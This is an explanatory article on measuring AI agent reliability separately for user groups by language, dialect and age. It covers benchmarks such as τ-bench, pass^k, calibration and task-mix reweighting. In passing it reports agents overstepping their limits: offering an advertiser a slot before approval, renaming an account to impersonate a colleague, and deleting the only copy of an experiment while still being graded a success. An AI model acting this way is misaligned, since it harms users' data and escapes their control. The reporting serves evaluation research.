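# Reporting AI Agent Reliability by User Group

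## What is performance reporting by group, and what changes when an AI system acts?

Performance reporting by group, also called disaggregated evaluation, means testing an AI system separately for different groups of people and publishing each group's result instead of one figure for everyone. Researchers developed it for classifiers, programs that take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label. An AI agent works on a user's request by taking a series of actions, such as searching, editing files or changing a booking, often while talking with the user. People who speak different languages or dialects, or who use a screen reader, may get different results from the same agent, and the classifier method needs some changes to measure these differences.

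### Tables for classifiers

An influential early example concerned software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of the face. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the authors split the scale into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates came out like this:

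| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the "everyone" column would conclude that Microsoft's product was right about 94% of the time. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have misled the buyer, by suggesting that Face++ had a general problem with dark skin. It got 16.5% of darker-skinned people wrong, but its error rate for darker-skinned men was the lowest of its four groups.

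Picture quality might have explained the result, because the portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, where picture quality was consistent and both skin types were well represented. Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women in that set.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish figures of this kind with every model they release. The figures would go in a model card, a one- or two-page document that describes what the model is for and how well it works. They would cover cultural, demographic and phenotypic groups (phenotypic traits are physical ones, such as skin type), and also instruments and environments, since a face detector may do worse with a certain camera or in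 poor light. The choice of groups depends on what the model is for.

It also recommended reporting results for intersections, meaning groups that combine two or more traits. The argument for this came from law. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid lost a suit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were White and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job. The judges could not have seen this from separate figures for women and for Black people.

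One of the two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. For each combination of age (young or old) and gender, it gave four error rates: the share of unsmiling faces labelled as smiling, the share of smiling faces missed, the share of "smiling" labels that were wrong, and the share of "not smiling" labels that were wrong. Each rate came with a 95% confidence interval, a range that expresses the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of pictures. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for any other group, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole than among women. The card also listed limitations of the data, which had no labels for race or skin type and relied on annotators to judge age and gender by appearance. Developers adopted the name "model card" more readily than the content. In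 *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) found a substantial gap between the proposal and the cards that developers published.

### An agent exchanges a keyboard

The smile detector takes one photograph and returns one label, and the tester knows the right label. By contrast, a customer who wants to exchange two items has a conversation with a shop's agent. This example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It contains 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. An AI model, called a simulated user, plays the customer. It receives a private instruction and chats with the agent.

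In this task the simulated user plays Yusuf Rossi, who has received a keyboard and a smart thermostat in one order. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. The agent can act on the shop's database only through tool calls. A tool call is one action in which the agent names a software function and supplies its arguments, for example "look up the customer with this name and this postcode".

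When GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, handled the request, Yusuf declined to give an email address, so the agent identified him by name and postcode. It looked up the order and the catalogue, and reported that the exact keyboard he wanted was out of stock. Yusuf settled for one without a backlight and confirmed the exchange, which the agent then made. When the agent asked if there was anything else, Yusuf asked to exchange the thermostat too. The agent found a suitable model, got his confirmation and called the exchange function again, but the function returned an error. Under the shop's rules, which were in the agent's instructions, the exchange function works only once per order, so the agent should have collected both items before calling it. The agent misread the error and transferred Yusuf to a human.

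The trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including the messages, tool calls and their results. The end state is the condition of the database when the agent stops, in this case with the keyboard exchanged but not the thermostat. A grader, which can be a person, an AI model or a program, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it is a program that compares the end state with the one correct end state, determined in advance, and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required. Yusuf's attempt scores zero, although half of it went well. The rule can also miss failures, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that made a change without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy but could still pass.

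This score doesn't depend on who Yusuf is, which is typical. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found that none of four well-known agent benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench and Mind2Web) varies the demographic profile of the people involved or compares groups.

### What is different about an agent

In *Gender Shades*, the trait that defined a group entered the test once, with the photograph, whereas a customer's language or dialect is present in every message to an agent. If Yusuf wrote in Hindi, the agent would have to match a Hindi description of switches to an English catalogue, explain a price difference in Hindi, and recognise when he agrees. Each reply also affects his next message, so two customers with the same request soon have different conversations. A gap is the difference between two groups on some measure, in percentage points. A gap in the final score does not show where in the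 conversation it arose.

Some researchers therefore score the stages separately. *DUCX* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about chest X-rays, divides the differences between groups into those that arise from which tools the agent uses, how it moves between tools, and how the language model in charge reasons. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for email assistants and finds more than one cause. Padding a request with chatter mainly made it harder for a keyword search to find the right email. When the request was only a hint, the assistant could answer wrongly even when it had the right email.

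Success also depends on many steps, so small differences between groups at each step can add up. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time for one group, it completes the task about 90% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). At 97% per step for another group, it completes about 74%. A two-point gap per step becomes a gap of nearly 17 points in completed tasks. Real steps are not independent, and agents can recover from setbacks, as GPT-4o did when Yusuf withheld his email address, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Yao and colleagues did find that tasks requiring more database changes were harder. In 19% of the 36 failures they examined, the agent handled only part of a request that had several parts.

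The customer also affects the result. Yusuf's private instruction was to get everything done in one go, yet he described the keyboard first and left the thermostat for later. If he had listed both items in one message, the agent might have exchanged both. But customers cannot know a shop's internal rules, and Yao and colleagues suggest that agents should cope with all kinds of users. The user has an even larger role in a successor benchmark that *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. Its 114 telecom tasks resemble technical support, and both the user and the agent make tool calls.

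*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the AI model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. An agent's success rate is therefore always specific to the users it was measured with. So a low rate for one group is not evidence that its members are bad at asking, and a rate measured with one kind of user cannot be assumed to apply to others.

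Finally, an agent can succeed at a request once and fail at the same request the next time, whereas a photo classifier normally gives the same photograph the same label. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks set in simulated working days at an organization, with other AI models playing the colleagues. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it completed 84.0% of them at least once but only 50.0% every time. In one task, the agent worked for a television station and had to tell people that a network broadcast would displace a local show. It did this properly in one run, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed.

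Variation between runs makes it harder to compare groups. If a task succeeds half the time no matter who asks, and a tester runs it once for a speaker of each of two dialects, the two results will differ half the time by chance. This variation may not show up in the totals. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of the same agent can have nearly the same success rate but different results on many individual tasks. No setting reliably removes the variation, either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it, and still found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

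Not every test shows this much variation. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks in ordinary desktop applications five times each. In one configuration, it fully succeeded on 40 tasks every time and on five tasks never, so the result varied between runs on only the other five. The simulated workdays probably showed more variation partly because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had already failed. Task length may also matter. *ARIA* (2026), which used an agent to test the screens in cars, repeated six scenarios five times each. Scenarios of one to three steps always ended the same way, and those of more than seven steps did not. Six scenarios are very few, but because variation differs between tests, testers have to measure it on their own tasks.

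*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines three sources of variation in agents' results: chance during execution, ambiguity in the request, and changes in the agent's approach from run to run. The amount of ambiguity might differ between user groups. If an agent has to guess more often at what speakers of one dialect mean, those speakers would get less consistent results as well as worse ones. Capturing that difference requires reporting more than the success rate for each group.

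### Which groups, and why phrasing is not one of them

The evidence on agents covers users grouped by language, dialect, age, disability (mainly blindness and low vision) and speech (accents and speech impairments). Users are the people who give the agent its task. Agents can also treat people unequally when making judgements about them, as with the patients whose X-rays an agent reads in *DUCX*, but those patients are not the agent's users.

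The traits overlap, as they did in *Gender Shades*. For their American comparison, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so their dialect figures are also race figures. They divided both groups into three age bands, which gives the kind of intersectional groups that model cards were meant to cover.

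Phrasing style is different because the same person may write formally to a bank and casually to a friend on the same afternoon. Chen and colleagues treat directness, formality, length, emotion and grammatical correctness as features of a request, separate from varieties of English such as Indian or Nigerian English. Even for the varieties, they made the test sentences by applying grammatical rules, without involving speakers, and they state that their claims concern "system behavior rather than speakers".

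Style can still contribute to a gap between groups if some groups use a particular style more than others. Suppose that hinting at a request instead of stating it lowers an agent's success rate by 10 percentage points, and that one group hints in 30% of its requests and another in 10%. Hinting then lowers the first group's overall success rate by 3 points and the second's by 1, which creates a gap of 2 points. Tests that only reword requests can measure the 10-point drop, but finding out how often each group hints requires studying how its members actually write to agents.

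## Which results should be reported for each group?

An agent's main reported result is usually its success rate, the share of single attempts that succeed (also written pass@1). Two groups can have the same success rate and still get very different service. The rate does not show how successes are spread over tasks and repeated runs, or what happened in failed attempts, so a report by group needs several other numbers.

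### Success over repeated attempts

Any-of-k success, written pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. It comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program among many attempts. All-of-k success, written pass^k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves in every one of k attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be consistent.

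An agent might serve two groups. For group A, it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. For group B, it succeeds half the time on every task.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| All-of-3 success | 50% | 12.5% |
| Any-of-3 success | 50% | 87.5% |

Group B's chance of three successes in a row is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Its chance of three failures in a row is also 12.5%, so at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. Which group is worse off depends on the task. People in group B can retry a failed document search, but a failed attempt to issue a refund may already have moved money. People in group A gain nothing from retrying, but they can learn which tasks to do some other way.

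Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate all-of-k success as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With three successes in five runs and k = 3, one of the ten possible choices contains only successes, so the estimate is 10%. Cubing the observed 60% success rate would give about 22%, and this method overestimates on average. The estimate for any-of-k success is 1 minus the share of choices that contain only failures. Testers then average the estimates over tasks.

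Real agents can look much like group B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. The choice of measure also changes how far apart models appear. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models and found that any-of-5 success ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while all-of-5 success ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

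The gap between groups also depends on the measure. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares agents' results in English with their average in ten other languages. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 14.0 points on single attempts, 9.1 points on any-of-3 success and 17.5 points on all-of-3 success. The agent could often still solve a task in another language, but less dependably. Most of the other agents were like group A, failing the same tasks every time. A developer who published only any-of-3 success would report about half the gap found with all-of-3 success, so a report should include all three measures.

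### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to build a broader framework with twelve measures in those four areas. They used it to compare models, but testers can compute each measure from a single group's attempts.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Group A therefore scores 1 and group B scores 0.

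Under this formula, an agent can score high by failing consistently. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task scores 0.64, while one that succeeds on 70% scores 0.16. A badly served group can therefore have the higher consistency score, so the figure is misleading without the success rate beside it. The score also depends on the number of runs, K, because chance adds 4p(1 − p)/K to its expected value. With five runs, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, successes and failures can never split evenly, and group B would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Testers should use the same number of runs for every group.

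The framework's other consistency measures cover whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and whether its resource use varies. Two groups might have identical outcomes even though delays are much less predictable for one of them.

Robustness is the success rate under some disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, changed data formats (by renaming fields, for example), and reworded requests with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most models were robust to the tool failures and format changes, but their robustness to rewording varied widely.

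A tester would compute each group's robustness by dividing its disturbed success rate by its normal rate. This ratio leaves out any gap between the groups' normal rates. If one group falls from 80% to 72% and another from 40% to 36%, both score 0.9, even though the agent succeeds twice as often for the first group. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) subtracts instead, which would give losses of 8 and 4 points and make the better-served group look more fragile. Neither summary is adequate without the success rates used to compute it.

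Predictability concerns whether the agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. There are three scores:

- Calibration is 1 minus the average mismatch between confidence and results, so tasks rated at 80% should succeed about 80% of the time.
- Discrimination takes every possible pair of one successful and one failed task, and gives the share in which the successful task had the higher rating.
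- The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Calculating calibration for everyone together can hide errors that cancel out. If an agent always reports 80% confidence but succeeds 90% of the time for one group and 70% for another of equal size, its overall calibration is perfect even though it is off by 10 points within each group. Both groups have a calibration score of 0.9, but only the second group has reason to distrust the agent's assurances, because the agent succeeds less often than it predicts. A report should therefore state whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident for each group.

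Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are. The rules for a customer service agent include checking the customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. An AI model checks the record of each attempt for violations. Compliance is the share of tasks without violations. The worst violation in each of the other tasks gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the harm score is 1 minus the average weight. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight.

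This combination can also hide a difference between groups. Minor violations in 10% of one group's tasks and serious ones in 2.5% of another's both produce a safety score of 0.975. A table with the number of violations at each level of severity would show the difference. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

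### How small differences compound

As in the earlier ten-step example, if all N steps must succeed and each succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability p to the power N. Over 20 steps, a 99% success rate per step gives an 82% task completion rate and 98% gives 67%, so a one-point gap per step becomes a 15-point gap in task completion.

The formula ignores recovery and correlated mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls it a useful baseline but says data have not confirmed it as a law. Wan and colleagues tested agents on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20, so they could check the formula. For nine of the longest chains, multiplying the single-subtask rates predicted 41.4% success, but the agents achieved 74.4%. Part of the difference came from the grading, which skipped earlier subtasks unless later ones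 depended on them. Wan and colleagues' other explanation is that an agent that does well early in a chain tends to do well later.

If step errors within a run were perfectly correlated, an agent that gets 98% of steps right would get every step right in 98% of runs and every step wrong in the other 2%. It would then complete 98% of its tasks, however long they were. If the same held for the group with 99% per step, the gap between the groups would stay at one percentage point.

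Recovery from mistakes can narrow or widen the gap between groups. If the agent repairs half its mistakes for both groups, their completion rates rise to about 90% and 82%. If it repairs half of them only for the group that already has 99% success per step, the rates are about 90% and 67%. The second case could happen when recovery depends on the user, who has to notice the mistake and explain the request again in a language the agent handles poorly.

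In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. A wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because their working environment exposed the errors. Computer-use agents were better at noticing mistakes but stayed stuck because they had less feedback.

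Step-by-step rates cannot replace the measured rate of completed tasks. To learn whether a gap between the groups grows on longer tasks, a tester should run both groups on tasks of several lengths.

### What to record besides success and failure

A failed attempt may include an omission (a required action that the agent did not take) or an unwanted action (one that the request did not call for). If an email agent writes a reply but never sends it, the user can ask again. An unwanted action may be harder to discover and undo.

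Different models fail in different ways, so one model might also fail in different ways with different groups. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main symptom. In 27.8% of the failures of OpenAI's o3-pro, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, compared with 1.9% of those of GPT-6 Astra.

One attempt can contain both kinds of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some software was stored, and then start a server. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. The server never started, and the account kept its new name.

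Unwanted actions also occur in attempts that pass. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader still marked the task as solved. Testers should therefore count harmful actions across all attempts. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish completing a task from completing it within the rules.

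Partial progress is worth reporting when the user can benefit from it. Wan and colleagues found that in 169 of 219 failed runs on the nine chains, the agent had made all the required changes and failed only because of an error in its final answer, such as a wrong value or a missing field. Yusuf benefited less from his half-finished exchange, because getting the keyboard meant he could no longer exchange the thermostat.

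An agent is sometimes right to refuse a task. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an agent behaves reliably when it stops or calls in a human because its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. A high refusal rate for one group could therefore reflect excessive caution or good judgement. To distinguish between them, a test needs both tasks that the agent should complete and tasks that it should refuse, with separate results for each type.

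Models can be good at going ahead when they should but bad at stopping when they should, or the reverse. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) separates tasks on which an agent should go ahead, change course or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks where it should go ahead than on tasks where it should stop, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the opposite.

Refusals also affect the denominator of the success rate. Wan and colleagues left another model out of their ranking because a safety filter blocked 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed, but only about 11% of all its runs. If a filter blocked one group's requests more often, a success rate based on the remaining requests would hide that difference.

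A count of the agent's clarifying questions is more informative if the tester also records how many were necessary. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the simulated user reveals some facts only when the agent asks for them, so an agent that never asks will fail. But asking users for information they have already given burdens them.

This burden is part of user effort, which also includes repeating, rephrasing, correcting the agent and waiting. Two groups may reach the same success rate even though one has to write twice as many messages. Testers can record messages, corrections and minutes per completed task. The number of steps is a less straightforward measure of how demanding a task is because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

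In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) suggest measuring the cost of running an agent by counting tool calls, retries and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Failed attempts also cost money, so if each attempt costs 10 cents, each success costs an average of 12.5 cents for a group with an 80% success rate and 20 cents for a group with a 50% rate. The difference grows if the second group's language needs more tokens for the same text.

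### Who decides what counts as success?

Yao and colleagues avoided disputes about success by writing tasks with only one acceptable outcome. If an instruction did not specify how the customer wanted to pay, for example, different runs could leave the database in different states. So they ran trial conversations and revised each instruction until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained. This makes grading simple, but many ordinary requests, such as "find me a cheap flight on Friday", have several good outcomes.

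A grader can handle such a request by checking what every acceptable outcome has in common: the flight leaves on Friday, it costs less than a stated amount, and the agent has booked nothing else. Li and colleagues use a somewhat similar method, checking the end state and side effects, so an agent can reach the result by any valid route.

The checks can still be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including mistakes in the answer key. In *APIFlow-Bench*, every model failed the same 18 of the 226 chains, and the grader for those chains checked steps that the instructions did not mention.

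Errors like these can create a gap if they affect one group's requests more than another's. For example, "dinner" means the midday meal in parts of England, so an agent that correctly understands a speaker from there will fail a test whose answer key assumes an evening booking.

Testers should ask people from each group whether they got what they wanted, though a satisfied user may not know that the agent changed the wrong record. The same result may also be more useful to some people than to others. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives the example of a technical legal question, where the outcome may depend on whether the user is an expert or a layperson.

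Simulated users can approve an agent's work too readily. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who asked an agent for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. The agent produced the image files. When an AI model played this user with two other agents, it gave similar approval to delivered files and to written prompts for making the images.

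Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the intended users and conditions, and evidence. When comparing groups, it makes sense for people from each group to help agree on the definition before the test. The report can then give the grader's results alongside the users' own judgements, and the share of cases in which the two disagree.

### Ways to summarise a gap

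The difference between two success rates can be expressed in several ways, and these can give opposite impressions. For example, a fall from 90% in one group to 80% in another is 10 percentage points, the same as a fall from 20% to 10%. The second fall is larger as a proportion of the success rate, which halves, but the first looks worse when measured by failure rates, which double from 10% to 20% in the first case and rise only from 80% to 90% in the second.

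| Summary | 90% and 80% | 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 2.0 | 1.125 |
| Worst-group score | 80% | 10% |

The difference between two groups' success rates is the easiest comparison to interpret. Whether the rate falls from 90% to 80% or from 20% to 10%, the agent fails on ten more requests in every hundred for the lower group. The ratio of success rates makes the fall from 20% to 10% look much worse, because the lower group gets half as many successes. The ratio of failure rates makes the fall from 90% to 80% look worse, because failures double. All three measures are correct, so a developer who publishes only one ratio can choose the more flattering one.

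The worst-group score is the lowest success rate of any group. It is useful for setting a minimum standard, since a developer cannot raise it by improving results only for other groups. But it does not measure inequality. An agent with success rates of 90% and 80% for two groups has the same worst-group score as an agent with 80% for both. If a report gives the success rate for every group, readers can work out whichever summary they need. The difference between groups in percentage points is a sensible summary to put first.

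The worst-group score also depends on how finely the tester divides people. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between their two American dialect groups was nearly 12 points among people aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over, a difference that a single figure for each dialect would hide.

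## What has to be the same for two groups to be compared?

If an agent succeeds on 80% of one group's requests and 50% of another's, the agent may serve the groups differently, or the groups may have asked for different things. Researchers use three designs to find out. A rewriting test keeps the task fixed and changes only the language or wording of the request. An assigned-task study gives people from different groups the same tasks to do with an agent. A field study follows people using an agent for tasks they chose themselves.

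| Design | What stays the same | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting test | The agent, the task and the correct outcome | Does wording alone change the result? | How members of a group really write, and how they respond when the agent goes wrong |
| Assigned-task study | The agent and the tasks | Do different people get different results on the same tasks? | Whether they would ever bring these tasks, and which of their traits causes a gap |
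| Field study | Often only the product | What results does each group get in ordinary use? | Whether a gap comes from the agent, the tasks or the choice of who uses it |

### Keeping the task fixed

A rewriting test works only if the new wording means the same as the old. Chen and colleagues used a program to confirm that each rewritten email request kept every number and protected detail, such as a username. An AI model judged whether the request still asked for exactly the same thing and whether it had the intended style. Two of the authors also labelled 120 rewrites independently. They agreed every time about whether the meaning had stayed the same, but only 82.5% of the time about style.

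Rewriting an instruction in any style might affect an agent, so Chen and colleagues also tested plain rewrites with no marked style. Of the 12 comparisons with the original wording, 11 showed no statistically significant change. The exception came from shortening instructions that were already terse. Without plain rewrites as a control, a tester could mistake the effect of rewriting in general for the effect of a dialect.

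In one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, the software rebuilt the conversation from the correct record before every turn, so an early mistake could not affect later turns. With such tight control, the benchmark measures how the agent handles each message but not how small differences build up over a real conversation.

In assigned-task studies, real people talk to the agent. Seshadri and colleagues picked 18 of the shop tasks in *τ-bench*, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They had measured difficulty by running every task five times with a simulated user. Each participant received four random tasks, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones. The researchers also removed cues about the customer's identity and behaviour from the instructions so that participants would write as themselves.

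Even when researchers assign tasks at random, they cannot randomly assign people to a dialect or a country, so speakers of two dialects may also differ in schooling or in experience with AI. Seshadri and colleagues used a statistical model to account for age, education, AI experience, frequency of AI use and task difficulty, and the gap between their two American dialect groups remained significant. An adjustment like this covers only the differences that researchers record. Adjusting for education can also hide part of the gap if unequal schooling is one reason why an agent works less well for a group.

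The groups should also be recruited in the same way. Seshadri and colleagues found most participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, but in Nigeria they relied on participants to recruit others. Outside the United States they recruited only people aged 18 to 34, so they compared countries within that age band. None of the participants owned the goods they were returning, so someone exchanging a thermostat in the study may give up sooner than a customer who needs a working one.

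### When groups bring different tasks

In a field study, the groups choose their own tasks, and their choices differ. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people in lower-income countries were more likely to use AI mainly for schooling (the rank correlation with national income was −0.64). In its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) found a similar pattern among users of its Claude models. Coursework took up the largest share of conversations in the poorest countries, and personal use was most common in rich ones. Programming also accounts for a larger share of use where fewer people use Claude, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), though that pattern is noisy.

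Two groups that give an agent different tasks can have different success rates even if the agent treats everyone alike. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, whoever asks. The group with the larger share of hard tasks will then have a lower success rate.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% of requests | 20% of requests | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% |
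| Group B | 20% of requests | 80% of requests | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% |
| Either group, reweighted to an equal mix | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% |

The whole 30-point gap comes from the mix of tasks, so it disappears when the tester reweights both groups to the same mix. Reweighting can also reveal a gap that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of one group's easy tasks and 30% of its hard ones, and 70% of that group's tasks are easy. The overall success rate for that group is 65%. A second group with rates of 90% and 40% and an equal mix of easy and hard tasks also gets 65%, although the agent's success rate is 10 points higher for the second group on both kinds of task.

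The choice of mix matters when the gap is larger for some tasks than for others. If two groups get the same results on easy tasks but differ by 20 points on hard ones, the reweighted gap is 4 points with 20% hard tasks and 16 points with 80%. A tester should therefore choose the mix before seeing the results and publish the success rate for each kind of task. Reweighting works only for kinds of tasks that both groups bring. If only one group asks for help with visa applications, the data can't show how the groups compare on that task.

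Testers need to label tasks "easy" or "hard" using something other than each group's own success rate. If a tester calls a task hard because group B fails at it, adjusting for difficulty will remove the gap that the test is meant to find.

A more serious objection is that the difference in tasks may itself be unfair. Suppose a company refunds customers in group A when they first ask, but turns down customers in group B and makes them appeal. Group A uses its agent for simple refunds, and group B uses its agent for appeals, which are harder. Reweighting correctly shows that the agent handles the same request equally well for both groups. But group B's requests still fail half the time, and the reweighted figures describe a world in which the company treats group B no worse than anyone else. A report needs the original totals to show what each group experiences and the reweighted figures to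 help find the cause.

### Why equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that results can differ between groups even when the model is as good as it could be and the data represent everyone properly. They study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. Using occupation and working hours, a model can predict this with near certainty for a full-time surgeon but not for a self-employed decorator. If one group has more people in unpredictable jobs, even the best possible model will have a higher error rate for that group. Since its predictions are already as good as the data allow, the only way to equalise the error rates is to make the model worse for the other group.

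Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what, to describe how groups can differ. In some diagrams a person's features influence the outcome, as working hours influence income, and in others the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. The last column of the table below applies to the best model that is not told which group a person belongs to.

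| Type of difference | In plain words | What the groups must share for the gap to disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group works longer hours, but the same hours bring the same chance of a high income | The same mix of features |
| Outcome shift | Both groups work the same hours, but one group is paid less for them | Matching on features or on outcomes is not enough |
| Label shift | A disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both | The same mix of outcomes |
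| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms | Matching on features or on outcomes is not enough |

Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. In each case, even the best possible model may perform better for one group than another. Except under covariate shift, knowing a person's group should improve the predictions, unless the other features already reveal it.

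The argument extends to agents only by analogy, because an agent does more than predict. The example of easy and hard tasks resembles covariate shift, because the groups bring different tasks but the same task has the same chance of success. The problem with "dinner" resembles presentation shift. Two groups may want midday bookings equally often, but one uses a word that the agent takes to mean the evening. Giving both groups the same tasks will not close the resulting gap in success, but the agent could close it by asking what time the user means.

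Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing an adjusted comparison beside the ordinary results by group. They reweight everybody's results to match one group's features, then compare the adjusted result with that group's actual result. In the example of easy and hard tasks, reweighting everybody's results to group B's mix gives 50%, which is also group B's actual rate, so the mix accounts for its low total. When Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on California census data, recorded features explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted who had public health insurance.

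Pfohl and colleagues point out that the adjustment cannot separate a difficulty that no model could overcome from a fault in this one. For example, the agent may fail at appeals because its developer tested it mainly on refunds. It would then fail equally often at both groups' appeals, so the adjusted gap would be zero, even though the developer could fix the problem and group B would gain most. Testers also cannot use a statistical method to decide which group differences they should adjust for. Pfohl and colleagues leave that ethical question open.

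### Who is missing from the data

All of these comparisons become less reliable if the data systematically leave out some people or attempts, which is known as selection bias. According to Pfohl and colleagues, the harm depends on what determines which cases are recorded. If selection depends only on a person's group and on features that the model uses, the best model for the recorded cases that takes group into account is still the best for everyone, although its average performance may change. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, even that model may be wrong about the full population, and more wrong for some groups than for others, and researchers can't detect this error from the recorded data alone.

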